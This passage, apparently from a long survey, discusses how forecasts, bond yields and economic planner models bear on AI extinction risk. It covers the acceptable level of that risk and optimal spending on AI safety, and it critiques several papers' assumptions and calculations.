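| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four outcomes were independent, their joint probability would be about 65 times as high under the specialists' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four have largely the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so together they provide little more evidence than one outcome would.

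The forecasters underestimated some technologies but overestimated others. They expected clean hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did in 2024. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended current trends.

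Expected dates have since moved earlier. In 2023 AI Impacts' respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In 2025 the institute's panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one by 2040, which implies a wait of less than 15 years. However, the panel's question also counted solutions reached with substantial help from AI.

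In the spring of 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the longest software tasks AI could complete 80 percent of the time would be 3.4 hours long. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Participants in the institute's study of epidemics had also underestimated AI's performance on the virology test.

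The implications of these mistakes for extinction risk are less clear. The panel's experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely as slow progress would. Multiplying the 2022 superforecasters' estimate of 2.13 percent by five gives about 11 percent, close to the specialists' 12 percent, but this overcorrects because the estimate already allowed for some chance of rapid progress. The skeptics in the 2023 study expected very capable AI and still put the risk near 0.1 percent.

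The institute also found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero, so nobody can use the tournament's scores to choose between 0.38 and 3 percent. This is a weak test, because 38 questions can't separate forecasters finely and many had nothing to do with AI.

### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event happens, a person who gave it a 70 percent chance scores 0.09, and one who gave it 20 percent scores 0.64. Lower scores are better, and people can use scores from hundreds of questions to judge whose probabilities to trust.

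If humanity survives to 2100, the superforecasters' forecast of 0.38 percent will score 0.00001 and the specialists' 3 percent will score 0.0009 (lower is better), but an answer of zero would beat both. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to calculate a score. A forecaster who cares only about the score should therefore answer zero, whatever the evidence. Even without this problem, a prize due in 2100 would motivate few people, and a single outcome can't show whether 0.38 or 3 percent was closer to the truth.

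The tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, which rewards people for predicting what other careful forecasters will answer. This gives them a reason to think hard before the outcomes are known. But it can't penalize a mistake that everyone shares, and nearly everyone in the tournament made the same mistake about AI progress.

Researchers can score forecasts of the steps that come before a disaster. The panel's experts predicted that losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI would reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Researchers can check those forecasts in a few years, though accurately predicting cybercrime losses would be only weak evidence that someone can judge the risk of extinction.

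### Reading beliefs from interest rates

Investors lose money when they are wrong, which may give their beliefs more weight than answers to a survey. In January 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in the essay *AGI and the EMH* that bond investors did not expect transformative AI soon. The EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. The three later developed the argument in the paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*.

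A real interest rate is the return on a loan after inflation. The discount-rate formula that Nordhaus and Stern argued over also describes this rate, with one addition:

r = δ + h + γg

The new term, h, is the yearly hazard of extinction. As before, δ is impatience, γ is risk aversion and g is growth. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later, or if they expect to be dead. Either belief reduces the supply of savings, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

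If δ is 1 percent, γ is 1, g is 2 percent and h is zero, the rate is 3 percent. It would rise to 11 percent if investors expected either growth of 10 percent a year or an 8 percent yearly hazard of extinction. A high rate could therefore reflect either expectation, but a low rate is evidence that investors hold neither.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish preferred bonds to stocks as evidence because faster growth would raise both company profits and the rate at which investors discount them, so its effect on share prices is unclear. They compared countries and found that real interest rates tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth. The evidence that extinction risk affects rates is less direct, and includes Cold War research in which people who feared nuclear war saved less. In early 2023 the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was only about 1.5 percent.

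A simple calculation shows how much a low yield can rule out. Let p be the probability that, before a 30-year bond matures, AI kills everyone or makes everyone so rich that repayment hardly matters. Lenders would pay about 1 − p times the usual price, which raises the yield by −ln(1 − p)/30.

| Probability p within 30 years | Rise in the yearly yield |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0.1 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.35 |
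| 50% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 5.4 |

A yield of 1.5 percent is hard to reconcile with a belief that AI will probably transform or end the world within 30 years. It is compatible with a 10 percent chance, which would move yields by only about a third of a point, as many ordinary events do. We therefore can't use bond prices to choose between the tournament's superforecasters and specialists, because both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 far below 10 percent.

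Critics doubt that prices would reflect even a strong belief that AI will cause extinction or an economic boom. An investor who bets on extinction and is right can't spend the winnings, and one who bets on a boom collects when money matters least. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that such an investor could profit earlier, once others came to agree and bond prices fell, or could borrow cheaply and spend the money now. Profiting from the fall in bond prices requires other investors to change their minds in time.

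Another objection is that the formula treats the whole economy as one household, but a boom might benefit mainly the owners of AI companies. Workers who expect to lose their wages have a reason to save more, which would push interest rates down. Bond traders may also be wrong. They had access to the same public evidence as the superforecasters, who underestimated AI progress when they gave an AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal in mathematics.

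Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), examined US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, this means the releases made investors expect slower growth or see less chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad. The study covers few releases, and other news also moved the market in those weeks, so the result is hard to interpret.

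By late 2025 the 30-year real yield had risen to about 2.5 percent, one percentage point higher than in early 2023. If AI were the only cause, the calculation above would imply that p had risen by about 26 percentage points. But government borrowing, central bank policy and heavy spending on data centers can also raise interest rates. Inferring beliefs about AI from 2026 yields requires separating these causes, which the formula cannot do.

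## Growth against extinction: how much risk would be worth taking

Whether the risk from AI is worth taking depends on the benefits as well as the probability of catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent might still want the technology if it would make everyone far richer or cure most diseases. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, models this choice as one made by a social planner who already knows how fast AI would make the economy grow and how dangerous it would be. The journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, appeared in 2024.

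### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's simplest model, running AI for T years multiplies consumption per person by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate that AI brings. It leaves humanity with a survival probability of e^(−δT). Here δ is the yearly hazard rate of extinction, not the impatience that the same letter stood for in the discount-rate formula. Jones supposes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount forever. Expected welfare is proportional to

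e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where c₀ is consumption today, u is the utility of consuming that much, and death has a utility of zero. The size of the population and the discount rate only scale the whole expression up or down, so they don't affect the best choice of T.

Running the AI a little longer raises consumption c at the rate g, which adds g × c × u′(c) to utility, where u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption. It also adds a chance δ of losing u(c) altogether. The planner should stop when the gain equals the loss:

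u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people or governments are willing to pay for small reductions in the risk of death, per expected death avoided. In the United States this is about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 per remaining year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

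Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, that risk is as bad as a 6 percent cut in consumption. Growth adds 10 percent, so the planner uses the AI. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and a year of life is worth more. The planner stops using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the annual risk is 2 percent, it is as bad as a 12 percent cut in consumption from the start, so the planner never uses the AI.

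The time it takes to get from six to ten depends on the risk aversion coefficient, γ. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(c/c₀). It reaches ten only when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or 55, which takes 40 years. With γ = 2, the value is 7c/c₀ − 1, so it reaches ten once consumption has risen 57 percent.

| γ | Years of running AI | Growth in consumption | Chance of extinction |
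|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The logarithmic planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity to raise expected utility by only 12 percent. Utility rises from 6 today to 10 if humanity survives, but the chance of survival is 67 percent, so expected utility is 6.7.

Jones says that his hazard rates are "completely made up", and small changes in them can greatly change the results. Whatever γ is, the planner uses AI only if the hazard is below g/6, or 1.67 percent a year. At 1.6 percent, a planner with logarithmic utility runs AI for two and a half years instead of 40.

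The figure of six is less well supported than its basis in real behavior suggests. It comes from people's choices about small risks of death, such as those of a dangerous job, but the model applies it to a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. Climate economists extrapolate similarly when they fit a damage curve to mild warming and then apply it to 6 °C of warming.

The value of a year of life also varies between people. With γ = 2, it is 2.5 years of consumption for someone who consumes half the US average. That person would accept AI even at a hazard of 2 percent, and would run it for more than five years at a total risk of 10 percent. Someone who consumes twice the average would refuse any hazard above 0.8 percent. Jones suggests that poorer countries may accept more risk than rich ones, and warns that the people who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Both comments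 appear in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a senior fellow.

### Why infinite wealth adds so little

Jones's second model lets the economy grow over time and offers a single choice between adopting AI permanently and never adopting it. Adoption carries a one-time chance p that everyone dies immediately. If W₀ is total discounted welfare without AI and W₁ is welfare with AI that turns out to be safe, the planner should adopt it when

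(1 − p) × W₁ > W₀

The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − W₀/W₁. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Jones adds the discount rate minus the birth rate, another 1 percent, to the death rate, so the planner discounts future utility by 2 percent a year.

With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, the utility of consumption is 7 − 1/c, which can't exceed 7 however rich people become. A constant utility of 7 is worth 7/0.02, or 350, which is the most that wealth alone can achieve. The table compares several futures.

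| Future | Discounted welfare | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 2% growth | 325 | |
| AI with 10% growth | 342 | 4.9% |
| AI with infinite consumption at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| AI with 10% growth and half the mortality | 458 | 29% |

Ordinary growth provides 325 of the possible 350, so even infinite consumption would justify a risk of at most 7.1 percent. With γ = 3, the highest justifiable risk is 1.9 percent for fast growth and 2.6 percent for infinite consumption.

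Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so a planner who maximizes it would accept any risk short of certain extinction for a chance at infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and considers it a reason to prefer γ above 1.

Bounded utility also implies, questionably, that new products cannot raise the limit on how good life can be. The economist Philip Trammell has pointed out that an infinitely rich person a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine. If new products do raise the limit, AI that invents them would be worth more than these calculations allow.

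### Longer lives and a patient planner

Better medicine raises the highest acceptable risk much more than wealth does. If AI also halves mortality, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, that risk rises from 4.9 to 29 percent with γ = 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent with γ = 3. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units" because both change how many years people live, so the falling value of extra consumption doesn't apply.

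Most of the increase comes from lower mortality, as the case of a single person illustrates. Someone who discounts the future by 1 percent a year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of dying values a constant stream of utility at 1/0.02, or 50 times its yearly amount. Cutting the chance of dying to 0.5 percent raises that multiple to 1/0.015, or about 67. To get this improvement, it would be worth accepting up to a 25 percent chance of losing everything.

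People who give great weight to future generations usually want more caution about extinction. Jones tests this by lowering the discount rate, net of births, from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. The rate can be negative because the planner counts everyone's welfare, and births add people. With γ = 2, the lower rate reduces the highest acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress. If AI also halves mortality, the lower rate instead raises the highest acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent.

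This happens because mortality acts as part of the discount rate. Without AI, the total rate is 0.55 percent a year (1 − 0.45). Halving mortality lowers it to 0.05 percent, which makes the same yearly utility worth 11 times as much. In this model the birth rate stays the same when people live longer, so lower mortality also makes the population grow faster forever. Jones shows that a large risk can be acceptable even without permanent growth. If the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, the population ends up twice as large, and a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50 percent for this.

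But the 91 percent limit is far above 50 percent, and it requires mortality to fall by almost exactly enough to cancel the rest of the discount rate. If mortality fell to 0.6 percent instead of 0.5 percent, the limit would be 74 percent.

### What survival is worth

Growiec and Prettner are far more cautious than Jones. They assume that AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, with a discount rate of 3 percent and γ = 1.5. Under these assumptions, their planner would accept at most a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction. One passage of the paper gives 0.0028 percent, but the table and later discussion give 0.28 percent.

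If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would accept AI only if humanity had at least 196 years left. This is almost the same result in another form, because at a 3 percent discount rate, the years after year 196 make up about 0.28 percent of the value of a constant future. For a danger that might appear 50 years after a takeover, the highest acceptable risk is about 1.2 percent.

Growiec and Prettner attribute their planner's caution to a realistic degree of risk aversion, but their assumption that bare subsistence has the same utility as death matters at least as much. They measure consumption as a multiple of subsistence, and their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Consumption would have to be 16 times subsistence to give Jones's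 figure.

The next table keeps their growth and discount rates but recalculates the acceptable risk with Jones's value of life.

| γ | Value of a year of life in their model | Acceptable risk in their model | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 years of consumption | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.0012% | 8% |

Jones adjusts the utility function for each γ so that a year of life is always worth six years of consumption today. Growiec and Prettner don't, so in their model a higher γ raises the value of survival as well as lowering the value of wealth. Most of the large drop between γ = 1 and γ = 2 comes from the higher value of survival. Nobody would give up 47,000 years of consumption for one more year of life, and market data on risky jobs don't support a value anywhere near that. With Jones's value of six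 years, certain extinction would become acceptable after about 63 years instead of 196.

Whether patience raises or lowers the acceptable risk also depends on γ. When Growiec and Prettner lower the discount rate from 5 to 0.2 percent, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction rises from 34 to 88 percent with logarithmic utility (γ = 1), because the planner gives more weight to the vast wealth of the distant future. With γ = 1.5, it falls from 0.28 to 0.08 percent, because ordinary growth would eventually provide most of the benefit.

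### Growth without AI, and time to prepare

Jones's first model compares AI with an economy that doesn't grow. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an essay for effective altruists, adds growth of 2 percent a year without AI and spreads the risk over time. With 10 percent annual growth under AI, a 1 percent annual risk of extinction and nearly logarithmic utility, these changes cut the optimal time to run AI from 37 years to 15 and the total risk from 31 to 14 percent.

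AI adds only eight percentage points of growth in this version, and extinction would destroy the growth that people could have had without it. With exactly logarithmic utility, the planner stops when the value of a year of life reaches

(g − g₀)/δ − g₀/ρ

where g₀ is growth without AI and ρ is the discount rate. If ρ is 4 percent, this is 8 − 0.5, or 7.5, instead of ten. The AI then runs for 15 years instead of 40.

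Houlden also lets the planner delay AI while researchers make it safer. In this version, AI brings 30 percent growth, and its yearly hazard starts at 1 percent and falls by about 10 percent for each year of delay. Houlden originally found that planners with little risk aversion should pause for 5 or 13 years and that more cautious ones should not pause at all. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction explaining that the code had stopped at a local optimum instead of the best choice overall. With the corrected code, pausing is optimal in cases where the original results had no pause.

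In a calculation with γ = 2 and a 2 percent discount rate, the best plan is to pause for about 14 years and then run AI for about six. The total risk of extinction is 1.5 percent, compared with 2.4 percent if the planner starts at once, but expected welfare is only about 1 percent higher.

Jones and Houlden both assume that a world without advanced AI faces no danger of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that if a dangerous technology already exists, growth can make people safer by speeding up technical solutions and making societies willing to pay more for safety.

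### The choice for people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom leaves future generations out of the calculation. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because everyone alive today will otherwise die of something. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching it with a risk x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

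(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence extended life only to 60 more years, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

The 97 percent figure depends on valuing a year of life in the 32nd century the same as one next year. With a 3 percent discount rate, 40 more years of life expectancy are worth about 18 years today and 1,400 more are worth about 33, so the limit falls to 44 percent. Bostrom also allows for people who value each extra year less the longer they have already lived. With the value of γ he takes from health economics, 0.26, this adjustment would lower the limit only from 97 to 93 percent if both lifespans were certain.

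Answers about when to launch are less extreme. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but about 2.5 percent of people die each year if life expectancy is 40. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls at a rate of 10 percent a year. A person trying to live as long as possible would wait a little over nine years, until the risk had dropped to about 19 percent. After that, each year of waiting would add more risk of dying from ordinary causes than it removed from the launch.

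In Bostrom's tables of waiting times, the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Very rapid progress in safety favors an early launch because the risk soon becomes small, but so does very slow progress, because waiting achieves little. He expects safety research to speed up once the dangerous system exists and researchers can study it directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth": develop the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

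The delays are short mostly because the calculation counts the survival of people already alive. The physicist Damon Binder, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), considered a similar choice for humanity as a whole, where ordinary deaths don't count against waiting because other people are born. According to Bostrom's summary, Binder's planner waits until the yearly improvement in safety equals the background risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year, the planner in the example above would wait nearly 40 years, until the risk from AI was about 1 percent.

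Bostrom notes that among people now alive, those who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than those who are young and comfortable. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic called the calculation technically correct but almost irrelevant to policy, and expected people to quote it in support of faster development anyway. Bostrom replied that he would not defend caring only about existing people as the correct view, but thought it could be part of a more complex one. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as an argument for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

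### Extinction and separate deaths

Jones's planner treats a year in which 10 percent of people die as equal to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, because each person faces the same risk. With eight billion people, both mean 800 million expected deaths. But if 10 percent die, the 7.2 billion survivors can have children, remember the dead and continue what they started, while extinction leaves nobody to do so. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse for this reason, and that allowing for it would lower the acceptable risk.

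If extinction is k times as bad as the same number of separate deaths, every limit in Jones's second model is divided by k. With k = 2, the 29 percent limit for γ = 2 and halved mortality becomes 14.5 percent, and with k = 10 it becomes 2.9 percent. No market provides an estimate of k, because people who accept pay for a dangerous job risk only their own lives.

harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, tries to derive the adjustment from the value of population size. In the original model, twice as many people are twice as good. If each additional person adds less than the one before, the loss of everyone weighs more heavily against the gain of a larger population. Depending on the formula, the acceptable risk ranges from 8 to 52 percent. One of the middle results, 36 percent, is unreliable because harsimony sets today's population to 1 and values population by its logarithm.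 The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the calculation gives the people alive today no value at the start.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, offer an evolutionary reason for treating the risk of extinction differently from the risk of individual death. A family can protect itself against individual deaths by having children, but not against the extinction of the species. In their model, a selfish person discounts next year's utility by a factor of (1 − M)(1 − m), where M is the yearly chance of extinction and m is the yearly chance of dying from other causes. For a family or a social planner with a constant population, births offset the other deaths, so the factor is just 1 − M.

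This leads to their paradox, in which people who come to believe that extinction is more likely give less weight to the future and so have less reason to invest in preventing extinction. If M rises from 0.1 to 1 percent a year, the chance that anyone is alive to benefit in 50 years falls from 95 to 61 percent. M plays the same role as the hazard term h in the formula for interest rates.

Even eliminating the risk of extinction for a year is no more valuable when the risk is higher. If the yearly chance of extinction is 1 percent forever, humanity can expect to survive about 100 years, and one safe year adds about one more. If the chance is 10 percent, humanity can expect to survive about ten years, and a safe year still adds about one. At the higher chance, a safe year avoids a greater risk but protects a proportionally shorter future, so the two effects cancel.

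Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. If people believe a project will lower M itself for years to come, they can approve it and become more patient at the same time. The paradox also depends on the danger lasting forever. If AI poses a 10 percent risk during one decade and almost none afterward, people who survive the decade can expect a long future, so getting through it safely would be worth far more than one extra year.

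### Acceptable risk and estimated risk

None of these models estimates how dangerous AI is. Jones stresses in SIEPR's article that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations. A planner still has to compare the acceptable risk with a forecast of the actual risk, and the outcome may depend more on the acceptable risk than on the forecast.

The 2022 tournament's median forecasts of near or total extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38 percent for superforecasters and 3 percent for AI specialists. If AI brings 10 percent growth and no medical progress, Jones's planner with γ = 2 would accept either risk, because the limit is 4.9 percent. Growiec and Prettner's planner, with a limit of 0.28 percent, would reject both, so the eightfold difference between the forecasts changes neither planner's decision. The comparison is rough because the forecasts include futures in which AI never becomes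 powerful enough to transform the economy.

In these models, the discount rate, the value of survival and γ affect the result as strongly as the discount rate affects the social cost of carbon, and the expected fall in mortality can matter just as much. Economists can't settle how much weight future generations deserve by collecting more data. But medical trials of treatments that AI helps to discover could provide evidence on whether AI would halve mortality, long before anyone observes an extinction risk.

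## Models in which spending, speed and rivalry change the risk

In most models that weigh growth against extinction, the planner can accept or refuse a risk but can't reduce it. In DICE, the planner can pay to cut emissions and so limit the damage. Some economists have built models of AI in which the risk can also be changed, depending on how much society spends on safety, how fast technology advances, or whether rivals are racing.

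### Buying safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the arrival of advanced AI as given and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. Extinction can happen only once, at the end of a period of T years. Its probability is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

- x is the share of income that each person spends on safety during the period.
- δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything.
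- φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove.
- N is the number of people, so Nx is total spending.
- α sets how quickly spending removes the removable part.

In the baseline, the risk without spending is 1 percent, half of it is removable, and the period lasts ten years. Spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable part, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. A second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625 percent, and no amount of money can bring it below 0.5 percent.

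Jones again values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. Ten years later, people have less time left to live, which together with a small discount for the delay lowers the figure to about 120 years. The planner counts only people now alive.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
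| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

These results come from the March 2025 draft, and the January draft has the same figures for risks of 1 and 0.5 percent. In the abstract of the published version, Jones keeps a more modest conclusion, that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considered.

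Jones also offers a rough lower bound:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP

The first number is based on the assumption that raising safety spending by 1 percent would reduce the risk by at least 0.01 percent of its size. The second is the risk, and the third is the value of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones wrote in his January draft that spending at least this much was "likely optimal", but by March he had softened this to "could be optimal".

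The best amount to spend can also be zero. In Jones's equation, with the other values at their baseline, this happens if the risk is below about 0.24 percent, if less than 12 percent of it is removable, or if spending a year's GDP would remove less than 15 percent of the removable part. Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs.

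### An error of units

The large percentages don't follow from Jones's value of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. If a life is worth 120 years of consumption, that reduction is worth 0.4 years of income, so the planner pays about four times its value.

The discrepancy comes from the units. The equation measures spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years, which makes safety spending look ten times as worthwhile as it is. When both are measured in years, the first dollar of spending in the baseline buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so optimal spending is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. Jones's results of 8.3 and 15.8 percent of GDP, reported for risks of 0.5 and 1 percent, are instead correct for risks of 5 and 10 percent.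 The rough lower bound of 1.8 percent also falls, to about 0.18 percent of GDP a year for ten years.

Safety spending can still be worthwhile after this correction. If one future generation counts as well, the best amount is about 5 percent of GDP a year even in the baseline. A simpler test does not need the equation. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years costs a tenth of a year's income, so for people now alive it is worth doing if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.08 percentage points.

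Jones chose a curve on which the first dollars help most, but no data support that shape over others. Suppose that spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. On Jones's curve, the first tenth of that spending removes 7 percent of the removable risk. It would remove 20 percent if the effect depended on the square root of spending, and 0.7 percent if the effect depended on the square, because research achieves little until it reaches a large scale. The choice of curve could therefore decide whether spending 1 percent of GDP a year passes the test.

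Jones motivates the model with Covid-19, when the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP while responding to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he acknowledges that this was not necessarily the right amount. Economists could count deaths under different responses to the pandemic, but they have no comparable record for AI. Growiec and Prettner also conclude that even unlikely catastrophes justify substantial investment in AI safety. Their planner values survival far more than Jones's does, and their conclusion depends heavily on that value.

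### Growing through the danger

Faster economic growth might also reduce the risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use two models to show how.

In the first model, every level of technology has its own yearly hazard. If the world takes ten years to pass through levels with a hazard of 0.2 percent a year, that period adds 0.02 to the cumulative hazard. Moving twice as fast takes five years and adds only 0.01. The yearly risk might rise sooner, but the total would still be lower.

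Stagnation is the worst choice in this model. At a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of survival is 37 percent after 1,000 years and 0.7 percent after 5,000. But faster growth helps only if later technology is much safer. If the hazard never falls toward zero, catastrophe is certain in the long run, however fast growth is.

A second model offers a reason to expect the hazard to fall:

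δ = δ̄A^α x^β

Here δ is the yearly hazard, and A is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume. They consume a share x of that amount and give up the rest for safety. The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. The exponents α and β set how strongly the hazard responds to technology and to the share consumed.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and people still consume everything they can, the hazard doubles. If they instead keep consumption constant and devote the whole gain to safety, x halves and so does the hazard.

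The planner at first consumes everything, and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, the planner buys more safety, for the same reason that Jones's planner eventually stops running AI, and the hazard falls. Economists call such a rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

The simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Growth is 2 percent a year, γ is 1.5, and the hazard today is about 0.1 percent a year. The hazard starts to fall roughly 25 years from now, and the chance that humanity never destroys itself is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance to just under 66 percent, because the world would skip ten years of danger.

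### What the growth argument needs

In the second model, long-run survival requires γ above 1. Otherwise extra consumption stays too attractive, and the planner never reduces the hazard fast enough to avoid eventual catastrophe.

Society also has to spend an enormous amount on safety. In the simulated example, the share that people consume eventually shrinks by about 1.2 percent a year, halving roughly every 58 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think this figure greatly understates the total because it omits spending that also serves other purposes and the cost of regulation.

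Faster growth can be disastrous if safety does not respond to it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, dividing the hazard by (1 + t)² after t years. Suppose the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^0.5. The cumulative hazard over all future time is then 0.02, and the chance of survival is 98 percent. If technology instead multiplies the hazard by (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and catastrophe is certain. AI safety rules could follow a similarly fixed schedule if legislatures take the same number of years to write them however fast the systems improve.

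The argument also assumes that all technology speeds up together, including both vaccines and the tools for making pathogens. It therefore doesn't support accelerating AI alone, which could bring the danger sooner without the technologies that would reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against using their result to oppose regulation, because growth reduces risk in their model partly by leading the planner to regulate strictly sooner.

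According to a forum summary of his *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objected that the 2020 version of the model made consumption the source of danger, when the most worrying risks probably come from technology. In the newer version, technology raises the hazard directly, which answers that objection. But the link between safety and reduced consumption is still an assumption, and some dangers may not become cheaper to control as people get richer.

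### Risk per year and risk per advance

The danger described so far accumulates for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk. Nuclear stockpiles are an example, because they could cause a catastrophe in any year they exist. Transition risk comes from making an advance, for example by running a dangerous experiment or launching a new kind of AI for the first time.

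If each of ten advances has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of surviving all of them is 90.4 percent, whether they take ten years or fifty. Speed matters only if making several advances at once changes the danger of each. The table shows the effect of making the same advances twice as fast with no change in safety measures.

| Source of the danger | Yearly hazard | Time taken | Total hazard |
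|---|---|---|---|
| Existing technology | Unchanged | Halves | Halves |
| Advances that are equally risky at any speed | Doubles | Halves | Unchanged |
| Advances that are twice as risky at double speed | Quadruples | Halves | Doubles |

The last row might describe a company that launches a second AI system before it has understood the first.

A permanent halt avoids all future transition risk but not state risk. A temporary pause only postpones transition risk unless people use the time to make the next advance safer.

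Safety policy can change how speed affects risk. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against many biological experiments at once, so faster research may justify more monitoring, which would make each experiment safer. Protective equipment doesn't work this way, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their equation exaggerates how much safety effort can be shared, and they leave open how speed affects transition risk overall.

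In the abstract of their paper's December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes a passage on the case where both kinds of risk exist. The safest growth rate may then have an upper limit, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk.

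The safest rate of progress can be above zero but much slower than today's. Suppose existing technology poses a risk of 0.1 percent a year, and progress at today's speed adds 0.4 percent, an amount that rises with the square of the speed. A century's worth of progress at today's speed then adds 0.5 to the cumulative hazard. At half the speed, the same progress takes 200 years at a total risk of 0.2 percent a year and adds 0.4, the lowest possible total. If the two risks are swapped, so that existing technology poses the 0.4 percent, the safest speed is twice today's.

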